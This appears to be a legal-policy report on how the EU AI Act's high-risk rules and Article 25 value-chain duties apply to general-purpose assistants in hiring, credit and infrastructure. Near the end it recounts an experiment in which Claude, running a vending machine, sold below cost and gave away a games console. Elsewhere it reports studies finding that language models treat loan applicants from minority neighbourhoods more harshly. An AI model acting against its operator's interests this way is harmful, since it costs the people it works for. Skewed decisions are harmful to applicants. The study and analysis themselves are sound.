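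They attribute most of the effect to style, such as readability and how closely a letter follows the advertisement. The effect also depends on which model the employer uses. When both documents were available, DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depended more than twice as much on the writing model as Gemini 3.5 Flash's did.

The two experiments are compatible. Xu and colleagues mainly compared AI text with human text, while Pagan and colleagues compared AI texts with one another and also showed the evaluators the CV. Together they suggest that people who write their own applications are at the largest disadvantage, at least if the employer gives the assistant little else to judge.

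Under a purpose test, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for this bias. It arises when the applicant's writing tool and the employer's assistant are used together, and their makers may never have dealt with each other. The applicant's tool is outside Annex III, and if the assistant's vendor has excluded hiring from its intended uses, neither vendor has a reason to test the combination. An audit of selection rates by race and sex, such as New York City requires for some hiring tools, would not reveal the bias either, because the bias does not depend on race or sex.

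### Credit: people, companies and small businesses

Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies) or to establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Creditworthiness is a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score is any representation of it. According to the Commission, the score can be a number, a ranking or a label. An assistant that reads a customer's bank statements and writes "low risk" has therefore produced a credit score.

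A credit-scoring system can be high-risk even if the organisation that runs it doesn't lend the money. A credit agency's system is high-risk if banks, landlords or telephone companies use its scores to decide whom to accept. The EU's Court of Justice considered this kind of arrangement, in which one company produces the scores and another uses them, in the SCHUFA case.

The limit to natural persons is hardest to apply to small businesses, as the Commission's own examples show.

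| Borrower | What the system assesses | Under point 5(b)? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who wants a mortgage | Income and payment history | Yes |
| A self-employed baker | The baker's personal finances | Yes, by implication |
| A self-employed baker | Only the bakery's business data | No |
| A limited company | Balance sheets and financial statements | No |
| A limited company whose owner backs the loan | The owner's creditworthiness | No, because the company is the main beneficiary |

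The Commission says that self-employed people count as natural persons even when they act commercially. But it considers that a system does not evaluate a natural person if it scores a self-employed baker using only the bakery's data. The classification therefore depends on the type of data used, although in both cases the baker usually owes the debt personally and may lose the same livelihood if refused credit.

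The last row is also hard to reconcile with the one above it. Software for assessing companies is outside point 5(b) as long as its provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. But the Commission also exempts the assessment of an owner who guarantees a loan, even though the owner will usually have to disclose their personal finances.

A general assistant makes these distinctions harder to maintain. A loan officer might give it a folder with the bakery's accounts, the baker's tax return and statements from one bank account used for both flour and school fees, and the assistant would use all of it. The vendor cannot know what the folder will contain, and the loan officer may not realise that the tax return affects the system's legal status.

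The kind of loan also matters, because the heading of point 5 refers to *essential* private services. The Commission counts mortgages, ordinary loans, overdrafts and payment services as essential, but not premium credit cards, holiday loans or borrowing to buy securities. A provider that relies on this exclusion has to show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services, which a vendor of a general lending assistant could hardly do.

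Point 5(b) does not cover a separate system that performs another task related to a credit decision, such as valuing a house used as security, setting an interest rate, monitoring existing loans or detecting fraud. A tool that checks payslips for forgery keeps the fraud exception even if the lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. The tool is classified by its stated purpose, even though an applicant it wrongly flags may be refused the loan, just like one with a poor credit score.

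### What is known about lending

According to a figure cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of these, 63% relied on other companies' AI for classifying documents, underwriting (deciding whether to lend) and scoring risk. If both figures are right, about 24% of lenders relied on other companies' AI for at least one of these tasks.

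These numbers have the same weakness as those for hiring. The survey reports document sorting, which may be clerical, together with underwriting, which is the lending decision itself. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, including statistical scoring models that lenders used long before general models existed, and they do not describe European banks. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae buy home loans from US lenders. Freddie Mac has required lenders to document and oversee their AI since December 2025, and Fannie Mae has done so since April 2026. These requirements suggest that lenders use AI often enough to worry both companies, but they don't show what the AI does.

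US lenders must report mortgage applications to the government, including whether they refused them and why. For a study of language models, Agarwal and colleagues used 8,373 applications refused in five states in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area that had a similar income level.

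The researchers then gave each application to a model twice, with the same income, debts, loan and property value but with data for a different neighbourhood each time. They never stated the applicant's race. They tested four small open models under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

Three of the four models refused applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. A version of that model trained on financial material still had large gaps.

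The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit that counted only approvals would have found it nearly fair. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority version. This difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. Reasons matter because applicants can use them to decide what to fix before they apply again.

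Agarwal and colleagues also tried to correct the models by instructing them to comply with fair-lending law, to ignore the neighbourhood's population, or to act as an examiner for whom using it would be illegal. None of these instructions reliably reduced the gaps, and in some cases they widened them. Across the models, the instructions also increased the disparity in the use of "Other", the vaguest reason and the hardest to contest. Lenders should therefore not assume that a fairness instruction solves the problem.

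This experiment measures the models' sensitivity to neighbourhood better than it predicts what banks do. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a bank would probably choose a larger one. The researchers gave them no credit history but did give them the percentage of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out. However, an agent with web access could look up the neighbourhood from the address on the form.

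Earlier tests, as summarised by Agarwal and colleagues, point in the same direction. Bowen and colleagues found racial disparities when they gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 experimental applications that stated the applicant's race. Cook and Kazinnik found that language models produced larger racial differences than the historical record. That record is itself unequal. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Differences remain after researchers account for income, debts and credit scores.

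Conventional machine learning can have the same problem. Gao and colleagues cite research by Fuster and others, which found that its use in credit markets can predict defaults more accurately and still widen the gap between racial groups. A bank's dedicated scoring system therefore needs testing too, but its provider knows it is selling a credit scorer, and the AI Act requires the provider to do the testing before release.

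### Infrastructure: only safety components

Point 2 of Annex III is much narrower than the other two. It covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant can be very useful to a power company without being a safety component.

The Omnibus of July 2026 changed the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). The old definition already covered components that fulfilled a safety function and components whose failure would endanger people or property. But it did not define the term "safety function", and the European Parliament and Council concluded that providers could not tell whether their products had one. The new text therefore ties the safety function to the system's intended purpose.

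They also added two rules to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems "solely used" to assist users, optimise performance, automate tasks, check quality or make a service more convenient or efficient, as long as safety is not involved. Paragraph 1b brings a system back in if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. In practice, a system is therefore a safety component if it is meant to reduce a danger or if its failure could create one.

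The second question concerns effects, which is unusual in a law that otherwise relies heavily on purpose. Paragraph 1a is also unusual because it refers to what a system is *used* for. An operator could in principle lose that exclusion by using the system differently, regardless of the instructions in the manual. How much weight a court would give the word "used" is uncertain, since the explanatory recital refers instead to systems *intended* solely for such functions.

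The effects test also operates within a purpose test, because point 2 still requires that someone intends the system to be used as a safety component in one of the listed sectors. If the vendor of an office assistant has clearly excluded such use, a dangerous failure in a waterworks does not by itself make the assistant high-risk. But the water company may have changed the assistant's purpose and become its provider.

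The Commission further limits point 2 to systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same leak detector could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but fall outside point 2 at a small one. Operators do not have to tell suppliers that they have been designated, so a supplier may not know whether its customer has been. The Commission points out that the supplier can choose to meet the requirements anyway.

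### When does an operations assistant become a safety component?

The draft guidelines give examples from each sector. Most depend on whether the system protects something directly or only informs the people who do.

| Sector | Outside point 2 | Under point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Answering questions about a network maintenance manual | Controlling the fire alarm in a cloud data centre |
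| Road traffic | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing the signals | Adjusting traffic lights |
| Electricity | Forecasting demand | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load or shutdown |

Not all the examples follow this pattern. The Commission includes a tool that translates between a traffic control centre and drivers, because clear communication keeps the public safe. Ordinary assistants translate every day, and translation involves no control over equipment. For electricity, the Commission includes one system that detects anomalies to support operators and excludes another that detects anomalies for operators to check. It says the excluded system merely enriches their decisions, but an engineer might struggle to tell the two apart.

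The Commission also published the draft seven weeks before the Omnibus was adopted. Under the draft, a system counts only if it performs one of six listed safety functions, such as preventing physical harm or detecting an urgent need for maintenance. That leaves little room for systems that qualify because their failure is dangerous. For example, the draft excludes software that forecasts imbalances in the power grid, although it acknowledges that errors could affect the grid's stability and cause supply faults. Under Article 6(1b), the software's classification would depend on whether such an error endangers anyone's health or safety. The Commission will need to revisit that example in the final version.

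Suppose a member state has designated a water company as critical, and the company gives its control room a general-purpose AI assistant. At first the assistant searches manuals and drafts shift reports. This is user assistance, and a mistake would be a nuisance at most.

The operators then have the assistant condense the night's 400 alarms into ten lines. If the summary omits a warning about chlorine, people could drink unsafe water. The Commission asks assessors to consider backups, so it matters whether the original alarm still sounds on a separate panel and whether anyone still checks it. If the operators now rely only on the summary, there is a good argument that the assistant has become a safety component, even though it controls nothing.

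Finally, the company lets the assistant change pump speeds to save electricity. Its purpose is still optimisation, which paragraph 1a normally excludes. But a wrong command could now burst a pipe, or lower the pressure so far that contaminated water seeps in. If no independent device prevents this, paragraph 1b applies. Control over equipment matters because an error in text can then have physical effects without a person acting on it. An assistant that can only adjust the office lighting also controls equipment but is harmless.

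### What is known about infrastructure

The draft's examples show what the Commission thinks companies may build, not how many have built such systems. They also rarely specify whether a system runs on a general-purpose model or on software trained for a single task, such as forecasting demand. A utility could truthfully report using AI throughout its operations even if none of the systems running its pumps used a language model.

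Secrecy makes the use of general models harder to study in infrastructure than in hiring or lending. The Commission observes that contracts with critical operators often contain confidentiality and security safeguards that limit what suppliers learn about operations. Researchers and the public are likely to learn even less. Researchers surveying operators would have to ask whether an assistant only reads data, recommends actions to staff, or can send commands itself, and operators might have good security reasons not to answer.

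Errors are also harder to measure in infrastructure than in hiring. Researchers can send thousands of invented CVs to a model and compare the answers, but they would need a realistic simulation of the water network, including rare combinations of faults, to test an assistant that manages water pressure. A good result for one waterworks might not apply to another with different pumps, alarms and backups.

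## Who is responsible when several companies each supply a part?

An employer, a bank or a waterworks can run a consequential AI system without having built any part of it. The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, so the companies in the chain need to know which of them is the provider. Article 25 determines when someone other than the original vendor becomes the provider, and what help suppliers must give. In the hiring example, who counts as the provider depends mainly on what the assistant's vendor wrote about hiring. If the vendor clearly ruled out that use, the employer may have to meet the high-risk requirements without the vendor's help.

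### Three ways to become the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives the current text, including the changes the Digital Omnibus made in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service,
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk, or
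- modifies the intended purpose of a system outside the high-risk category, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Of the three rules, only the one on names and trademarks mentions contracts. A bank that puts its logo on a vendor's credit scorer can agree with the vendor that the vendor keeps the obligations, though it is unclear whether that agreement binds an authority or only the two companies. An employer that gives an assistant a hiring purpose falls under a different rule, so it can pay the vendor to write the technical documentation but can't transfer its own status as provider by contract.

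The new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16, including technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and registration. For recruitment systems, it may carry out the assessment itself. The Omnibus also extended a simplified form of quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies. A small employer therefore has less to organise, but it must still document how another company designed and trained the software.

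Under Article 25(2), the first provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". The assistant's vendor would give up responsibility only for the employer's hiring version. It would remain the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else.

### What the first provider owes the new one

The original Act required the first provider to cooperate closely and to supply necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The Omnibus made these duties more concrete by requiring the first provider, where relevant, to share technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

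In the hiring example, the vendor might share its test results for CVs in different languages and warn that summaries tend to skip empty fields. It might also give the employer a test account to run 500 applications twice, with different names, and compare the rankings. The employer could try this test without help, but only the vendor knows which version of the model is running and when it will change.

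Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the company that changes a system to notify the original provider. The vendor may therefore owe help to an employer without knowing about the new use, and in practice the duty begins when the employer asks. The Omnibus also leaves open how much technical access is reasonable. Article 25(5) preserves the protection of trade secrets but gives no method for weighing that protection against the new provider's need for information.

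The duty to cooperate does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Without this exception, a vendor that never wanted to sell for hiring would have to share its files whenever a customer ignored its terms. The exception is of little use to the maker of a dedicated CV ranker, whose system is already high-risk.

The exception is poorly drafted because it sets aside all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. Read literally, it would keep a vendor that ruled out high-risk use as a provider of the employer's system, but release a vendor that did not. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. The rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would probably limit the exception to those.

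Schnurr also asks where a vendor must state the restriction and whether the vendor must support it with technical safeguards. It would make sense to hold the restriction to the same standard of clarity that the Commission's draft guidelines set for disclaimers. Otherwise a vendor could advertise its assistant for all of a company's work, persuade a court that this advertising doesn't make hiring an intended purpose, and still refuse to help because of one sentence in its terms.

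### The hiring example both ways

If the vendor advertised the assistant for shortlisting, or an authority decides that the assistant's broadly stated purpose includes hiring, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system from the first sale. It should have tested how the assistant treats applicants and supplied instructions for using it in recruitment. The employer has not changed the purpose, so it remains a deployer.

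A deployer's duties, mostly in Article 26, are lighter than a provider's. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

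Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score people's creditworthiness, must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Private employers normally don't have to. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a questionnaire for the assessment.

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council recognised that a deployer's own actions can cause bias, and they allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct it. This exceptional permission applies only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

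The employer can replace the vendor as provider by connecting the parser. The connection may be a substantial modification if the vendor's conformity assessment did not provide for it and the parser's errors make the rankings less accurate. A vendor that advertises that its assistant works with outside tools would find it harder to argue that it had not foreseen such a connection.

Suppose the vendor validly excluded hiring. When the head of personnel tells staff to have the assistant recommend five people for every vacancy, the employer probably becomes the provider. It also loses the right to the vendor's help under Article 25(2). It can still measure whom the assistant selects, but it does not know enough to describe the training data or explain the design choices. Most employers could not complete the technical documentation, so they would have to stop using the assistant for hiring or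 buy software from a company that accepts responsibility for that use.

That result is fair to an employer that read the ban and ignored it, but harsher on one whose recruiters drifted into the new use over several months. Applicants may be worst off, because the company legally responsible for the ranking is the least able to correct it.

A vendor might sell its assistant only for drafting letters and summarising meetings, without forbidding customers to change it into a high-risk system. The narrow description keeps the product outside the high-risk category, but the vendor is not exempt from the duty to cooperate.

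| What the vendor's documents provide | Provider of the hiring system | Help the vendor owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring is included, expressly or by a broad description | The vendor, from the first sale | Instructions and the other duties of a high-risk provider |
| A narrow purpose, with no ban on high-risk changes | The employer, once it changes the purpose | Full cooperation under Article 25(2) |
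| A clear ban on high-risk use | The employer, once it changes the purpose | None under Article 25(2), possibly some under Article 25(4) |

If the draft guidelines are adopted unchanged, few general-purpose assistants will be in the middle row. A vendor that does not exclude high-risk uses becomes the high-risk provider, and a vendor that does exclude them usually has no duty to cooperate. The Omnibus improved that duty for a kind of product to which it will rarely apply. *Recital 85*, as published by DATUREX, expects providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with high-risk providers "unless provided otherwise", and the exception for vendors that exclude high-risk uses does provide otherwise.

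### Does a new task modify the intended purpose?

The intended purpose is by definition the one the provider specifies, and the employer cannot change the vendor's instructions. An employer that asks the assistant to rank applicants has arguably just used the product against those instructions.

On a strict reading, therefore, a company modifies the intended purpose only if it acts like a provider, for instance by building a recruitment tool on the assistant and writing its own manual. The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse supports this reading. It covers uses outside the intended purpose, so the legislators evidently thought people could misuse a system without changing its purpose.

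On a broad reading, a company modifies a system's intended purpose simply by giving it a high-risk job. Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can become providers, and many deployers never write instructions for anyone else. A company can also be the provider of a system that it puts into service only for its own use. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) leans towards this reading, concluding that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk domain "would likely qualify" as modifying its purpose. In the paper on changing systems, Schnurr is less sure that this applies when personnel staff only use an assistant to summarise or compare CVs. The two views are compatible if the first concerns an organisation's decision to use a system for high-risk work and the second concerns how its staff habitually use one.

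The strict reading would leave a serious gap. If the vendor has validly excluded hiring and the employer's use doesn't change the system's classification, the assistant isn't a high-risk system, even if it ranks applicants every day. There is therefore no high-risk provider, and the employer has no deployer's duties under Article 26, which apply only to high-risk systems. But the broad reading, taken to its limit, would require a conformity assessment after a recruiter typed a single question.

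A better test is whether the organisation has adopted the use. A standing instruction, a saved prompt or a rule that the assistant must read every job application plays the same role as a provider's manual. An authority would still identify the purpose from documents and statements, but would look at the employer's rather than the provider's. It would also have to count habitual uses that managers tolerate, because otherwise an employer could avoid the rules by writing nothing down.

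### Written agreements with suppliers of parts

Article 25(4) covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system without becoming its provider. They and the provider must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The duty applies to suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the Omnibus explicitly added AI models. *Recital 88*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers that retrain models, test them or integrate them into software. Companies that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not.

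If the employer is the provider, it needs such an agreement with the parser's vendor. The agreement might require the vendor to report the parser's error rates for each language and to announce updates 30 days in advance. The employer may also be able to demand an agreement from the assistant's vendor. As Schnurr points out, Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use. The assistant's vendor could therefore have no duty to cooperate with a new provider but still owe help as a component supplier.

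The vendor would reply that Article 25(4) applies only to willing suppliers, and that it never supplied its assistant for a hiring system. The text doesn't support this reading, since it refers to parts that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system and doesn't mention consent. But a vendor that can close the customer's account for breaking its terms is unlikely to negotiate, so an employer should not count on Article 25(4).

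Agents make it harder for a provider to obtain the agreements it needs from suppliers. Schnurr describes a financial-advice agent that combines four specialised agents, for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. If a different company supplied each agent and each underlying model, the provider could need eight agreements, plus any for tools and data sources.

Agents also call outside services while they run. When an assistant searches the web for an applicant's name, the search company influences the result without knowing that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr thinks a written agreement would be particularly difficult to get in such cases. The open-source exemption rarely helps, because a search engine may be free to use without having an open-source licence. A sensible rule would exempt public services that don't know about the high-risk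 use, and make the agent's provider responsible for deciding which services the agent can reach.

### What model makers must tell integrators

Article 53 of the Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their systems. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that this documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of minimum contents also includes the acceptable use policy, the formats of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

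Unlike the high-risk rules, this duty is already in force and the authorities can enforce it. The AI Office is the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. It also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build systems on other companies' models. An assistant vendor can now report a supplier that withholds documentation.

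The employer is less well placed. It relied on the vendor to build the model into a product, and it probably has no contract with the model maker. Schnurr finds the same gap when a company uses a model through a cloud service. The company has a contract with the cloud business but may have none with the model maker or with whoever supplied the data for further training.

An integrator that trains a model further can also become a model provider, but only for its own changes. According to CMS, it then adds details such as its new data sources to the original documentation. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for becoming a model provider at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. A recruitment firm that trains a large model further on 50,000 old applications would be far below this threshold, but it would still be the provider of the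 hiring system it sells.

### Many hands and a moving target

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that such duties are enough. They argue that the Act tacitly treats an AI system as fixed, with clear boundaries at release, a fairly stable level of risk and a clear division of roles. They think these assumptions may hold for many conventional systems but are unreliable for agents.

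Their main illustration is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. It did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company improved the models and oversight, including by adding a second agent as chief executive. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Good results in one office were therefore poor evidence of how the system would perform in another. One experiment can't show how common this is, but an assistant that ranks job applicants could fail in the same way when it moves to an employer with different tools and staff.

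The Act is less static than this criticism may suggest, because providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and monitor their systems after release. The criticism applies better to classification and the conformity assessment, which come before release and are the basis for everything later.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that disclosure by providers does not solve the problem of many hands, in which several companies each control part of a system and none controls the outcome. Model makers have the technical expertise, while system providers and deployers understand the setting in which the system is used. No model maker can fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools. Gardhouse and colleagues cite experience in the United States, where software companies shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control.

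An invented example shows how disclosure can fail even when every supplier's statement is true. The parser's vendor reports that its product misses the degree in 2% of domestic CVs and 12% of foreign ones. The assistant's vendor reports that its summaries treat an empty field as a missing qualification. The model maker reports that its model reliably applies whatever criteria it receives. As a result, 120 of 1,000 applicants with a foreign degree appear to have none, compared with 20 of 1,000 with a domestic degree. Finding this disparity requires reading the disclosures together or testing the whole pipeline, and none of the three suppliers is responsible for doing either.

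Article 25 gives that job to the provider of the whole system when it identifies one. The objection of Gardhouse and colleagues is therefore strongest when a company doesn't know it is the provider, or knows but cannot get the information. They acknowledge that the amended Article 25(2) partly addresses the need to manage risks during deployment. Even this may overstate its effect for general-purpose assistants, given the exception.

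Supervision is also divided. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises, with some exceptions, systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. National authorities supervise most deployers. If the assistant's vendor also makes the model, the AI Office would normally supervise the vendor, and a national authority would supervise the employer. If the employer becomes the provider of the hiring version, supervision of that version would apparently move to the national authority, because its provider would no longer belong to the model maker's group.

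### Can contracts close the gap?

Defenders of the Act can answer that Article 25 requires more than disclosure. Access for testing lets the new provider look for faults that appear only when the parts are combined. A written agreement can specify which company tests the whole pipeline, how much notice suppliers give before an update, and who pays for repairs. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that their teams of AI agents did better when one member was responsible for the safety of the finished product.

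CERRE (2025) agrees with much of this diagnosis. It notes that agents shift "much of the relevant risk to deployment choices" and that the Act barely addresses cloud and model platforms. It recommends stronger cooperation and information-sharing after release. This fits the Act's existing structure, so legislators could adopt it more quickly than a new basis for regulation.

There is little evidence yet about what companies agree to in practice. In one example, a June 2026 contract appendix titled *EU AI Act compliance*, the software vendor Unless accepts the role of "provider" under the Act. A customer that buys on these terms knows who the provider is, as long as it uses the software for the purpose the vendor intended. If the customer gives the software a new high-risk purpose, Article 25 can make the customer the provider, whatever the appendix states.

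By contrast, the conditions on hiring in OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies of autumn 2025 impose duties on the customer, and they do not replace a supplier's promise of documentation or test access. One appendix and two policies are far too small a sample to describe the market, but they show that a contract can clarify responsibility or simply pass it on to the customer.

Which of these happens will often depend on bargaining power, since a small employer buys on the vendor's standard terms. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms, which the employer could at least ask the vendor to use. But Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk customers if the duties look uncertain or excessive. That would be a loss in fields such as medicine, where AI can be especially valuable.

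Enforcement is another weakness. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Article 25 now covers suppliers of AI models but sets no penalty itself, so any fine must come from the Act's penalty rules or national law.

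Contracts can assign most of the responsibility when an integrator deliberately builds a hiring pipeline and sells it, because the integrator knows its suppliers and the pipeline's purpose, and can refuse to buy from a company that won't cooperate. Contracts help very little when three employees of a company have built a pipeline by accident, because no one has noticed the system and so no one negotiates terms for it.

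The Commission has promised guidance on these questions. Its list of planned guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes a set on responsibilities along the value chain. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office would develop them during 2026. No draft or final version appears to have been published by early December.

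### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Article 25 allocates regulatory duties but gives an injured person no claim for damages. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives them one in some cases. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs online. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some circumstances.

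The directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant or someone wrongly refused a loan, because lost income or discrimination is not enough on its own. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if people also use the data privately. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so these people have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

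Suppose a waterworks assistant leaves a chlorine warning out of its summary, and residents fall ill. They could claim against the assistant's manufacturer, and also against the model maker if the manufacturer built in a model whose defect made the assistant defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable to the residents for the full amount, and the companies divide the cost afterwards. Their contracts can affect how they divide it but cannot reduce what the residents receive.

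For this kind of harm, joint liability addresses the problem of many hands more directly than disclosure does. The residents still have to prove a defect, but not how much of the damage each supplier caused. Joint liability also gives the model maker and the assistant's manufacturer a financial reason to share information beforehand, since either may have to pay for the other's mistake.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A vendor whose terms excluded use in control rooms could point to that exclusion, but a court might still find the product defective if the vendor could foresee that utilities would use its assistant to summarise alarms.

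If a company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service, it counts as a manufacturer itself. A water company that rebuilds the assistant to control its pumps could be in this position. The original vendor remains liable for defects that existed before the modification. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the vendor stops being the provider of the changed system.

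Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They must presume a product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that skipped its risk management could therefore find it harder to defend itself against an injured person. The provider may argue that a wrong summary is only information, which is not a product under the directive. That argument looks weak when software generated the summary, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it under the new directive.

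## Which legal tests look past the stated purpose?

Under the AI Act, it is hard to prove that a company intended its software for hiring if the company has written nothing about hiring. Some other laws depend less on what companies write. In medical-device law, courts and regulators can infer a product's purpose partly from its design or the way a company sells it. Under data-protection law and several American rules, how much a system's output influences a decision matters more than the system's purpose. The AI Act's newest ban can apply when a harmful output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

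| Test | What an authority or court examines | Main example | Can a company apply it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent from objective evidence | Documents, design, sales and known customers | Medical devices | Partly |
| Role in the decision | How far people rely on the output | Credit scores | Rarely |
| Foreseeable output | What the system produces on request, and what prevents it | The ban on AI-made intimate images | Mostly, by testing |

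### Medical devices in the EU

EU medical-device law defines intended purpose in nearly the same way as the AI Act, using the manufacturer's instructions and promotional material. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted that definition in three cases relevant to the hiring example.

*Brain Products*, decided in 2012, concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to the law firm Covington's note on the case, *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the manufacturer, BioSemi, did not design ActiveTwo for diagnosis or treatment, and researchers used it to study cognition. The CJEU ruled that such a product falls outside the medical-device rules if its manufacturer does not intend it for medical use, even if it otherwise fits the definition of a device.

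William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that a product suited by its nature *only* to medical use is a medical device, whatever its manufacturer calls it. This rule would not cover an AI office assistant, because it has many uses.

The CJEU's *Snitem and Philips France v Premier ministre* (2017) dealt with software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The Court held that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it, since the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose. Software has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of excessive doses or dangerous interactions, but not if it only archives, collects and transmits data. The Court inferred the purpose largely from what the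 software did with the data.

In hiring, this reasoning would distinguish the parser, which rearranges information, from the ranker, which analyses it. It would also protect the vendor of a general assistant, because use in a personnel department would not by itself make the assistant a hiring system.

In *Snitem*, the CJEU also classified software module by module. Only modules with a medical purpose need CE marking, and the manufacturer must identify where those modules begin and end. If AI law followed this approach, an assistant's built-in "Compare these CVs" feature would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but its calendar would not. This approach is more precise than classifying the whole assistant, but it works badly for pipelines. The directive that applied in *Snitem* classified devices separately even when manufacturers intended them for use together, which is the opposite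 of the combined-system rule in the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The most recent case, *Diagramm Halbach*, concerned blank wristbands that a company sold for hospital staff to print with patients' names. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) explains that the promotional material linked the wristbands to safer medication and blood transfusions. A German trade association argued that this made them medical devices. On 2 July 2026 the CJEU ruled that they were not. It held that only information about a product's use determines its purpose, so general statistics about treatment errors don't count. A medical device must also be objectively capable of a medical function, and these wristbands only identified people, as a nameplate would.

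Heuking, a German law firm, thinks the function requirement both keeps harmless products out of the medical-device rules and stops manufacturers from evading those rules by not mentioning a medical purpose. The first effect follows from the judgment, but the second is doubtful. If a medical device needs both a medical purpose and a medical function, requiring the function can only remove products from the rules. The requirement could bring in a product with no stated medical purpose only if a court treated the product's function as evidence of its purpose. *Snitem* offers some support for doing so, and Osborne Clarke notes that the manufacturer's wording is only one element of the definition.

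The judgment does not interpret the AI Act, but the two definitions are similar enough that assistant vendors will probably cite it. A brochure statement about how slowly companies fill vacancies would arguably provide only context, while "Shortlist your applicants in minutes" describes a use. The slogan "One assistant for all your company's work" also describes a use, although a very broad one, so the judgment doesn't settle the dispute over paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines.

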